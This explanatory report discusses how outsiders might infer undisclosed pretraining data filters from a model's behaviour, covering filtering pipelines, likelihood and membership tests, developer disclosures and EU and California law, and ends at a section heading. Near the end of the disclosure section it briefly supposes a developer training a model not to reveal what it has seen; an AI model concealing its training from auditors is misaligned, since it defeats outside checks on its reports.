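# Inferring undisclosed pretraining data filters from a released model's behaviour

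## Pretraining filters and the measurements used to look for them

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Developers discard most web pages before training starts. Some pages are junk, some repeat other pages, and some are removed for their subject, such as pornography, personal data, or material that might help somebody build a weapon. A developer's filtering policy is the set of rules for removing pages, including the thresholds and purpose of each rule.

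Many developers now publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. They publish the training data much less often. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model entries from 17 families, points out that access to the weights does not guarantee access to the training data, code or documentation. It says this matters because earlier audits of public datasets found that filters disproportionately excluded text associated with minority identities. The question is whether an outsider can tell what a lab filtered out when it releases the model but not the data.

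### What happens to a web page

Suppose Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web and gives the archive away, has saved a page of lecture notes from a virology course. The page has a couple of thousand words on how viruses enter cells, some equations, and a practice question at the end. The steps that follow are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released its data and code with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for most of these steps, starting from 252.6 billion documents. Other developers use similar steps, though not always in the same order.

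A program called a parser first strips the menus and markup from each web page and keeps the text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says that open-source parsers often corrupt or drop mathematics and code.

Some filters are simple rules. One checks a page's web address against a blocklist. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million domains, which its pipeline applies before processing any of the page's text. Another rule checks the page's language. The dataset in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) keeps a page only if a classifier gives it an English score of at least 0.65. Other rules drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols.

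A common rule discards pages with too few alphabetic characters, on the assumption that they are garbled, so it can also remove lecture notes with many equations. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that the traditional rules kept only 32.6% of their documents, while a version with looser thresholds and an exemption for pages on mathematics, science and code kept 87.3%. Reflection ran a similar check on the technical web pages it had chosen to keep and found that the usual rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens. A model could therefore be weak at quantitative virology even if nobody decided to filter out virology.

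The filtering rules also miss some nonsense text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found one page in FineWeb from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. The language filter had classified the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

In Olmo 3, the rules cut the pool to 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then reduced it to 12.8 billion by removing exact copies, to 9.8 billion by removing near-copies, and to 9.7 billion by removing passages that recur across many pages. The Olmo team kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, so the lecture notes might disappear from one address while almost the same text survives at another.

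A quality filter removes text that scores as poor training material, whatever its subject. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to separate instructional and explanatory writing from ordinary web text, sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then dropped low tiers and repeated high ones up to seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed at least one token to pretraining, roughly 1.2% of the starting number. Such severe cuts are normal. For example, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) calculates that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open dataset, keeps 2.1% of the data in its original pool.

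Quality filters change the mix of subjects in the data, even though they are meant to select pages regardless of subject. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examined the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, the "educational" portion of FineWeb. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their average score in all 26 subject areas, and at the usual thresholds some subjects were heavily over-represented. *Organize the Web* (2025) reproduced only the mix of topics and formats that a quality filter produces, choosing pages at random within that mix. This recovered part of the filter's benefit, which suggests that the filter shifts topics but also does more than that. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, the quality model removed much more than average from games and online communities and very little from religion, a difference due mostly to broken formatting. An outsider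 who finds that a model knows little about a subject therefore has to consider that a quality filter may be the cause.

A topic filter removes text because of its subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built one to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. It first looks for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these words to be checked further. The rest can go to a classifier, which estimates the probability that a document is unsafe and rejects it above a set threshold. In the paper's example, the filter keeps advice to cover one's cough and removes a text on the steps needed to create a pathogen. The lecture notes fall in between, so whether the filter keeps them depends on the threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, 8.42%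 of the pretraining documents, and would almost certainly remove the notes.

A page could be filtered out because it contains a practice question. In decontamination, developers remove text that overlaps with benchmarks, the standard tests for models, because a model trained on the questions will score too well. Reflection removes a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item. A 52-token question has 40 such sequences, so 12 matches are enough, and a single copied stretch of 24 tokens contains 12. Checks like this can delete too much, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a whitelist of permitted phrases that its developers added for this reason.

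What a filter removes depends on its mechanism as well as its target. A blocklist matches words or addresses regardless of context. A classifier scores text, and the developer chooses the cut-off. A stricter cut-off removes more unwanted text but also more harmless text. Excluding a whole source, as RefinedWeb's domain list does, also removes the site's harmless pages. All three methods drop entire documents.

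In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as the test subject. One version, loss masking, keeps the medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a placeholder. Both versions keep the rest of the document, so the question of whether that document was in the training data has no clear yes-or-no answer.

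### Stages of training and levels of access

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Before release, most base models go through midtraining, a late stage on a smaller amount of selected data. O'Brien and colleagues call this stage annealing. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

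A base model is more useful than a post-trained one to an outsider looking for a pretraining filter, because post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows, and a refusal can look like ignorance. But developers do not always release the base model, and Ettinger and colleagues note that there is none for Qwen 3 32B. Base models may also be trained on more than web text, as with Olmo 3, whose midtraining data included instructions and worked reasoning. Filters can differ by stage too. For one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist in pretraining and added the classifier for annealing.

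What an outsider can measure depends on access. With text only, the outsider can send prompts and read replies. With token probabilities, the outsider can also see how much probability the model assigned to each token. With full weights, the outsider can inspect the model's internal activity and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for a similar division, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also classes token probabilities as grey-box. Weights are strictly the stronger form of access because anyone who holds them can compute the probabilities, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built the system.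 If that information covered the data pipeline, outsiders would not need to infer most of the filtering from the model's behaviour.

### Likelihood, perplexity and error rates

Most of the tests start from one quantity. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

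Perplexity turns this into an average per token, so that texts of different lengths become comparable:

perplexity = exp(−log p(x) / T)

Take the sentence "The virus spreads through mosquitoes", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives the following probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| virus | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| spreads | 0.50 | −0.69 |
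| through | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| mosquitoes | 0.04 | −3.22 |

The log-likelihood is −9.21. Dividing it by five and reversing the sign gives 1.84, and exp(1.84) is about 6.3. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 6.3 equally likely tokens at each step.

Suppose a second model assigns the same probabilities to the first four words but only 0.004 to "mosquitoes". Its perplexity on the sentence is 10, and its log-probability for the last word is 2.30 lower than the first model's. This difference between a model and a reference is called a likelihood gap. A filter on writing about insect-borne disease could produce such a gap, but so could a smaller model size or a different mix of websites in the training data.

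Real differences of this kind can be large even without a topic filter. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained small models of identical size on different public datasets, all drawn from Common Crawl. On text from DCLM-Baseline, the model trained on that dataset reached a perplexity of 32.3, while the model trained on C4, an older dataset, reached 54.8. Some of that gap may be due to layout, since the text extractor behind DCLM-Baseline very often puts line breaks between sentences.

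A tester who uses a score to decide whether a text was in the training data needs to know how often the score is misleading. Members (texts that were in the training data) should score higher than non-members. If four members score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five non-members score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the member has the higher score in 15 of the 20 possible pairs of one member and one non-member. The AUC is the share of pairs in the right order, here 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0.

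AUC measures the ranking, but deciding which items are members also requires a cut-off. If the tester calls everything above 5.5 a member, the test catches three of the four members and wrongly flags one of the five non-members, which is a false positive rate of 20%. In a test for filters, a false positive is a report of a filter that does not exist. At a 20% rate, a tester who checks 100 unfiltered subjects should expect about 20 false reports.

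Developers judge their own filters with the same metrics. On a small set of pages that Reflection hand-picked to be tricky, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, DCLM's quality classifier had an AUC of 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's had 0.52, and Reflection's own had 0.91. Reflection's high score is not very surprising, since it wrote the test. The low scores show that developers may have very different ideas of a good page, so an outsider cannot assume that a page one quality filter would reject is missing from another developer's data.

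### Five claims about missing text

People who say a lab "filtered out" something can mean quite different things. The possible claims range from weaker to stronger, and each stronger claim needs evidence that the one before it does not.

1. This text was absent. The virology notes were not in the training data.
2. This dataset was absent. None of the university's course pages were in it, which takes evidence about many texts.
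3. This category was depleted. The data held less virology than it otherwise would have, which calls for some baseline: less than what?
4. This rule removed it. A blocklist containing "pathogen" did the work, rather than deduplication, a quality score or the rule about alphabetic characters.
5. The developer meant to remove it. Keeping virology out was the purpose of the rule and not a side effect.

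Statistical methods are most developed for detecting particular documents or collections in the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, tests single documents and whole collections, and identifies suspicious subsets of a collection while controlling the error rate. However, its tests are designed to detect texts that a developer used, and failing to detect a text is weaker evidence than detecting one.

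The lecture notes mentioned earlier could have dropped out at almost any step of the pipeline, and in several of those cases a model that knows too little virology would look much the same from outside. Intent is even harder to establish, including for researchers who can see inside the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the internal activity of a base model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with that of its post-trained version. The two diverged sharply on politically sensitive topics concerning China. The paper does not call this deliberate, because the comparison cannot separate behaviour installed on purpose from other effects of post-training.

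## What developers disclose about their filters

The only direct evidence of why a developer removed text is the developer's own account. Most of these accounts appear in a model card or system card, which a company publishes alongside a model. Since August 2025, EU law has also required companies to publish a summary of their training content. These documents help show what a developer wanted to remove, but they contain almost nothing about how much text the filters removed or how often they made mistakes.

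### Model cards and system cards

OpenAI made one of the clearest statements about a topic filter for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material from an earlier model, GPT-4o.

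That sentence establishes that OpenAI used a topic filter and meant it to remove biosecurity knowledge, both of which would be very hard to infer from the model. But it omits most of the filtering policy. A reader can't tell whether the filters were blocklists, classifiers or both, where OpenAI set the cut-off, what share of the text it removed, or whether virology lecture notes stayed in.

The card does include tests of the finished model. OpenAI trained the larger model further, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology and chemistry. Even then, the model did not reach the level OpenAI calls High. To show that the filter was the reason, OpenAI would have needed to run the same test on a version trained without it. OpenAI also found that, on most evaluations, at least one existing open model scored close to the further-trained version, so these scores do not show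 that gpt-oss is unusually weak on biology.

Statements about newer, closed models are vaguer. The table below compares the gpt-oss card with four documents from 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two summaries are filings under the EU law.

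| Document | What the company says it removed or reduced | How |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | Personal information | A "data processing pipeline" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra EU summary, September 2026 | Duplicates, personal information, illegal content, some piracy sites, text that fails quality or safety filters | Website opt-outs, a US government piracy list; possibly keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers |
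| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 EU summary, July 2026 | Illegal content | "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 system card, 2026 | Duplicates; no other category named | Deduplication and "classification" |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss model card, August 2025 | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | CBRN filters from GPT-4o |

None of the developers in the table disclose their filter's thresholds, the share of data it removed, its error rates or its measured effect on the model, so the table has no columns for these.

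OpenAI's two Astra documents are dated a day apart, and the legally required one is more informative. In it, OpenAI discloses that it used the US Trade Representative's Notorious Markets list, a public list of markets associated with piracy, as "a signal" when deciding which websites to exclude. This is the document's most checkable detail, because an outsider could look up the listed sites and test whether the model knows text from them. But a positive result wouldn't prove the disclosure false, since the list was only one signal and the same pirated text may appear on other sites.

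OpenAI commits to less in its passage on illegal content. The company writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. This statement would still be true if OpenAI had used none of them.

Neither Astra passage on training data mentions biology, so OpenAI may still be using GPT-4o's CBRN filters under the heading of safety filtering, or it may have dropped them. In the system card, OpenAI also attributes some of Astra's better alignment to changes in the composition of its pretraining data. That could mean removing some kinds of text, adding more of others, or both.

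Anthropic's "classification" is just as ambiguous, since a language filter, a quality filter and a topic filter can all be classifiers. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a topic-filtering experiment in which Anthropic researchers used a classifier to remove harmful CBRN text and then trained models from scratch on the rest. The experiment is not evidence that Anthropic filters the data for its released models in the same way.

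The Mythos 5 card offers a little indirect evidence about pretraining filters. Its list of Anthropic's protections against misuse of the model's chemical and biological knowledge includes real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty and security for the weights, but no pretraining filter. The card also reports that the model can give specific, actionable information relevant to known weapons, enough to save even experts substantial time. If Anthropic did filter such material from the pretraining data, the model either kept a good deal of dangerous knowledge or regained it later.

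Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but runs behind additional classifiers. When a biology question triggers one of these classifiers in Anthropic's apps, an older Claude model answers instead. That reply is therefore poor evidence of what Fable 5 learned in pretraining.

Developers have been somewhat more forthcoming about decontamination, the removal of benchmark questions, because it affects whether people believe their scores. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked the flagship models of 30 developers as of September 2024. A developer passed if it released its training data, or if it reported how much the data overlapped with its benchmarks and clearly explained how it had measured this. Nine passed, four by releasing the data and five by publishing an analysis or describing how they filtered out test questions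 beforehand. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method, and Anthropic and DeepSeek failed because they had published no analysis.

### Recipes that anyone can rerun

The developers of Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb published fully open recipes, releasing working parts of their pipelines, such as code and trained classifiers, along with the resulting data. An outsider who wants to know what one of these filters does to the virology notes can run the filter on them. Reflection did something similar when it scored its own hand-picked pages with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers. The scores gave more information about those two filters than a phrase like "filtered for quality" can.

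Even a partial description of a filter helps if it is specific. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues explain that their biology filter sends a document to a classifier if it contains at least two terms from a blocklist. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model. They trained it on papers supplied by the makers of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and on synthetic text from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

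An outsider can use each of these details to predict how the filter behaves. A page that mentions only one listed pathogen term in passing should survive, even if the classifier would have flagged it. The classifier was trained on research papers and machine-written text, so it might be less reliable on a forum thread or a badly scanned manual. OpenAI's sentence about gpt-oss describes a filter with much the same purpose but lacks the detail needed for such predictions.

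### What published filters remove in practice

Knowing exactly which filter a developer used still leaves the question of what it removes from real web pages. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, investigated this with 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They looked at sentences that mention a person's gender or regional origin, and ran four published filters on them:

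- Hatebase, a list of slurs, mainly racist and misogynist ones
- Shutterstock, a list of sexual words that Google researchers used in building C4
- the toxicity classifier that comes with Dolma, the open dataset made for the first Olmo models
- HateBERT, a classifier built on posts from Reddit communities that Reddit had banned for abuse

All four filters target offensive text of some kind, but their results differed widely. Of the sentences that mention Central Americans, the sexual word list flagged 99.3%, the Dolma classifier 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. A developer who wrote only that it had "removed toxic content" could have used any of these filters.

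The word list also flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The slur list flagged a slightly smaller share of sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than cisgender people (5.7%), because it lacks the relevant vocabulary.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 76.8% figure therefore means that the word list flagged about three in four of the sentences about transgender people in that sample, not that it would remove the same share of all such sentences on the web. The study is better evidence about how the filters differ than about how much web text each would remove.

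Still, the pattern can mislead anyone trying to infer a filter from a model. Suppose a developer uses the sexual word list to keep out pornography, and an outsider later finds that the model is weak on writing by and about transgender people. The outsider could correctly infer that the training data had little such text, but would be wrong to conclude that the developer had set out to remove it.

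In a 2021 study of C4 that Stranisci and colleagues cite, Jesse Dodge and colleagues documented that blocklists of this kind suppress non-pornographic text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts. C4's developers had published their word list, but it took a separate study of the dataset to show whose writing the list had removed.

The audit also covered three guardrails, models that check prompts and replies while an assistant is in use: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark. To compare them with the filters, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

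κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The sexual word list had a kappa of 0.50 with both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge and 0.25 with Llama Guard, while the other three filters agreed only weakly with every guardrail. This overlap makes it hard for an outsider who can only read a chatbot's replies to tell why it avoids a subject. The cause may be the pretraining data, a guardrail that reacts to similar words, or both.

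Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. Only one of the four filters, the Dolma classifier, flagged a sentence explaining how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it. One of the students wanted to keep that sentence because removing it would take health information away from people with warts.

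Those percentages are not the filters' error rates on the open web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students are also a very small panel. They agreed on 85% of decisions, but their kappa was only 0.46. Both answered "keep" most of the time, so by the formula above, chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

Filters also let through text that guardrails reject. Of 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, or roughly 1.5% to 4.2%. Many of Llama Guard's labels concerned intellectual property and privacy, which none of the four filters was designed to catch. The students rarely agreed with the guardrails, so not all of these sentences should be counted as dangerous text that the filters missed.

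### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of open-weight models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes the form they must fill in.

Only one field in the form is specifically about removing content, and it covers illegal content. The Commission asks for a "general description of measures taken" to keep such material out, such as blacklists, keywords and classifiers. It lists child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works as examples. It excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", so providers don't have to describe quality filters in this field. A filter that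 removes virology lecture notes seems to fall outside the field too, since the notes are legal. A provider could therefore fill in the field correctly without disclosing the filters that most affected its model.

Other parts of the form come close to filtering but miss it:

- The provider gives the size of its training data after pre-processing, in one of three very broad ranges. For text, the top range is anything above 10 trillion tokens. Nobody can work out the share removed from that.
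- If the provider used only part of a large public dataset, it should describe its general approach to choosing that part. Both OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl. OpenAI mentions opt-outs and the piracy list, while Anthropic gives no approach for choosing pages from it.
- The provider should list the top 10% of domains from its own crawling, measured by the amount of content. A full list could expose a source-level filter, because a large website's absence would stand out. OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe kinds of site, such as patent repositories and maths sites.

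The obligation began in August 2025, but compliance was slow. At first some companies offered only a paragraph in a model card. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes one such paragraph from Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro. The paragraph lists data sources, including the company's business operations and synthetic text, but a list of sources doesn't show what Google discarded from them. As late as March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

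Enforcement started on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that summaries were hard to find and often vague. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content. Most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so an outsider could not tell which pages the filters were applied to. The lab found no mention of measures against child sexual abuse material in xAI's section on illegal content.

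The number of known summaries has since risen to 80, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, AI Accountability Lab's running assessment of them. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
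| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades cover the whole summary, not just the parts on filtering, but Apertus's high marks show that a developer can answer the Commission's questions properly. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could not find one. One is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the obligation took effect. The lab does not list Alibaba's Qwen models, either as having a summary or as missing one.

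California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified it, and why. An honest and detailed answer would reveal a filter's purpose, which is the hardest thing to infer from a model's behaviour.

A developer can also answer such a question in a few general words. Anthropic has posted a document under the law, and *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, labelled it 100% AI-generated. The file's title still began with "DRAFT". These facts suggest that Anthropic may have taken little care over the document, but they don't show that its contents are false.

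### Reasons for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that developers compete partly on how well they choose their data, and a rival could easily copy an effective quality filter. The European Commission accepted this argument and says it designed the template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". That phrase is close to a definition of a filtering policy, so the gaps in the filings are partly what the EU intended.

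Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges where the organisation's own blueprint had called for exact figures on the size and composition of datasets. The commercial argument for secrecy is much weaker for some facts than for others. Competitors could use a published classifier, but they would gain very little from knowing what share of documents it removed. Several developers have already reported how much their training data overlaps with benchmarks without releasing the data. A filter against weapons knowledge is presumably less of a competitive advantage than one that improves a model's mathematics.

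Secrecy might also make filters harder to evade. Someone who wants to get spam or deliberately misleading text into a training set could use a published blocklist to avoid the listed words. This is a reasonable objection to publishing exact word lists and cut-offs, but it doesn't justify withholding a filter's purpose, the share of text it removed or its error rate on a test set. It also applies less to ordinary pages that a topic filter catches by accident, since a lecturer who posts virology notes, for example, isn't trying to evade the filter.

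Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers release a filter's word list together with figures on how often it flags text about different groups. The figures would be useful even if a developer won't release the list. With them, users of C4 would have known about its missing pages without anyone having to investigate.

Longer forms would not necessarily produce better information. OpenAI's list of methods that it "may" have used, for example, fills the field without telling readers which ones it did use. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) compare AI data disclosures with nutrition labels on food, and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

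Disclosures can also be wrong, and outsiders have sometimes shown this. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported excellent results on programming problems from the website Codeforces and claimed the test was uncontaminated. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues recount that later testing found the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Such a drop is hard to explain unless the model had seen the older problems, even if the newer ones were somewhat harder.

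GPT-4 is nevertheless one of the nine models that passed their survey, because OpenAI had published an overlap analysis and the quality of the analysis was not a criterion. They think outside tests can check a developer's figures but cannot replace them. The tests depend on assumptions about how often a text appeared in training, and a developer could train a model not to reveal what it has seen.

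## What a model's behaviour can establish in principle

To check a developer's account of its filters, an outsider has to reason backwards from the model's behaviour to the training data, and from the data to the rule that selected it. This is an inverse problem, and inverse problems are hard when different causes have the same effect. That can happen at either step. A blocklist containing "pathogen" and a ban on a few hundred virology sites might leave nearly the same pages in the training data. Two different sets of pages might also produce models that behave alike on every prompt the outsider tries.

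Some of these ambiguities are permanent. If two rules remove exactly the same pages, no one can distinguish them by testing the model, even with full access to the weights. The same is true of two developers who ran the same rule for different reasons. More often, the rival explanations predict somewhat different behaviour, and the outsider has to decide how much an observation favours one over another.

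### A worked example

Suppose a base model gives unusually low probability to the vocabulary of virology. The developer may have used a topic filter, or a quality filter that happened to discard a lot of technical pages. It may have crawled different websites from its competitors. Or the data may be no different at all, and the model is just small. Say the outsider starts with 25% on each explanation. Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities:

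P(explanation | observation) = P(observation | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(observation)

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and the results are rounded.

| Explanation | Start | Chance of weak virology vocabulary | Updated | Chance of normal scores on the same sites' botany pages | Updated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | 25% | 0.9 | 39% | 0.9 | 66% |
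| Quality filter | 25% | 0.6 | 26% | 0.3 | 15% |
| Different sources | 25% | 0.7 | 30% | 0.2 | 11% |
| No difference in data | 25% | 0.1 | 4% | 0.9 | 7% |

For the topic filter, 0.25 × 0.9 is 0.225. The products for all four explanations add up to 0.575, so the topic filter's updated probability is 0.225 / 0.575, or about 39%. The observation is very likely under a topic filter, but the filter's probability rises only from 25% to 39% because two other explanations predict the observation nearly as well. Only the explanation that the data was no different becomes much less probable.

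Testing fifty more virology words wouldn't help much, since all three remaining explanations predict low scores on those too. The outsider needs a test for which they predict different results, such as the model's score on botany lecture notes from the same university sites. A quality filter that penalises lecture notes, or a crawl that skipped those sites, would probably have excluded the botany notes as well. If the model does fine on the botany notes, the probability of a topic filter rises to 66%.

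Even then, the outsider would be wrong about one time in three. The second update also assumes that the two observations are independent under each explanation. The table treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but a developer may well have used both kinds of filter. The bigger problem is that, to measure numbers like 0.9 and 0.2, somebody would have to train models with and without each filter and compare how they behave.

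### Why membership tests fall short of proof

The same gap is central to an argument about the simpler question of whether a model was trained on a particular text. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on their work. The argument is roughly as follows.

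1. A suspicious score is convincing only if a model that had not trained on the text would rarely produce it. In other words, the test needs a low false positive rate.
2. That rate is a fact about other models. It is the share of models, trained in the same way on the same data minus this text, that would still give the suspicious score.
3. Outsiders have none of those models. They don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining a large model would cost far too much anyway.
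4. The available substitutes don't estimate the right quantity.
5. So outsiders cannot show that the false positive rate is low.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. The most common substitute is a set of texts that cannot have been in the model's training data, such as articles published after its training ended. But newer articles discuss newer events, and this distribution shift may make them harder for the model to predict, regardless of membership in the training data.

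A false positive rate measured on later articles may also be wrong for the article being tested. If half of all models trained without that article would predict it well by chance, but all of them would predict the later articles poorly, the true false positive rate for the article is 50%. A tester who checks only the later articles would estimate it at zero.

Researchers have tried to remove the shift by comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. This limits the test to a narrow window, which may contain no members. For example, a developer whose latest data is from February 2023 may have last scraped a given site a year earlier, so that site's January 2023 articles would be non-members too.

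Another proposal compares how likely a model finds a published text and its unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne". Publishing a text changes the rest of the web, so a fair comparison would need a second web on which people had discussed Leo Osborne for decades.

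Three designs escape the argument:

- A publisher can hide a random string in its pages before anyone crawls them. If it draws one of 1,000 equally likely strings, and the test requires the string to be among the model's ten most probable, a model that never saw it passes at most 1% of the time.
- A publisher can watermark its text by using a random key to favour some words over others, then look for the same bias in the model's output.
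- A tester can get the model to recite a long passage. If very many continuations were plausible and the tester tried few prompts, reciting the right one by chance is extremely unlikely.

The first two designs work because someone made a random choice before training, so we can calculate the false positive rate by counting the possible choices, without a comparison model. The recitation design relies on a rougher count of plausible continuations.

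The argument applies to filters with little change. Anyone who claims that a developer filtered out virology needs to know how often the same pipeline, without that filter, would have produced a model equally weak on the topic. O'Brien and colleagues could answer this for *Deep Ignorance* because they trained models with and without filtering, but nobody outside OpenAI can answer it for gpt-oss.

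This argument applies only to proof. An outsider can still form a reasonable opinion from rough estimates, as in the worked example, but can't attach a trustworthy error rate to that opinion.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

All three of those designs can show that a text was in the training data, but not that it was absent. If a model recites a page of the virology notes, that is evidence it was trained on them, but a model that can't recite them may have been trained on them once and forgotten them. Forgetting is normal. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models remember text from late in training better than text from earlier on.

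A hypothetical test flags 20% of members and 5% of non-members. Starting from even odds, a positive result raises the probability that the text was present to 80%, since 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. A negative result raises the probability that it was absent to only about 54%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54. A negative result is therefore weak evidence of absence when the test misses most members.

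Showing that the data contained no virology also means ruling out every page, whereas one page is enough to show that it contained some. Near-copies make absence even harder to establish. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests often flag close neighbours of a training example as members. A positive result on the lecture notes might therefore come from a similar page that the filter missed, even if the filter removed the notes themselves.

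Normal performance on a subject is weak evidence that the developer did not filter out pages about it. If a developer deleted every virology page, the model would still learn a fair amount about viruses from news coverage of pandemics.

### Inferring what share of the data has a property

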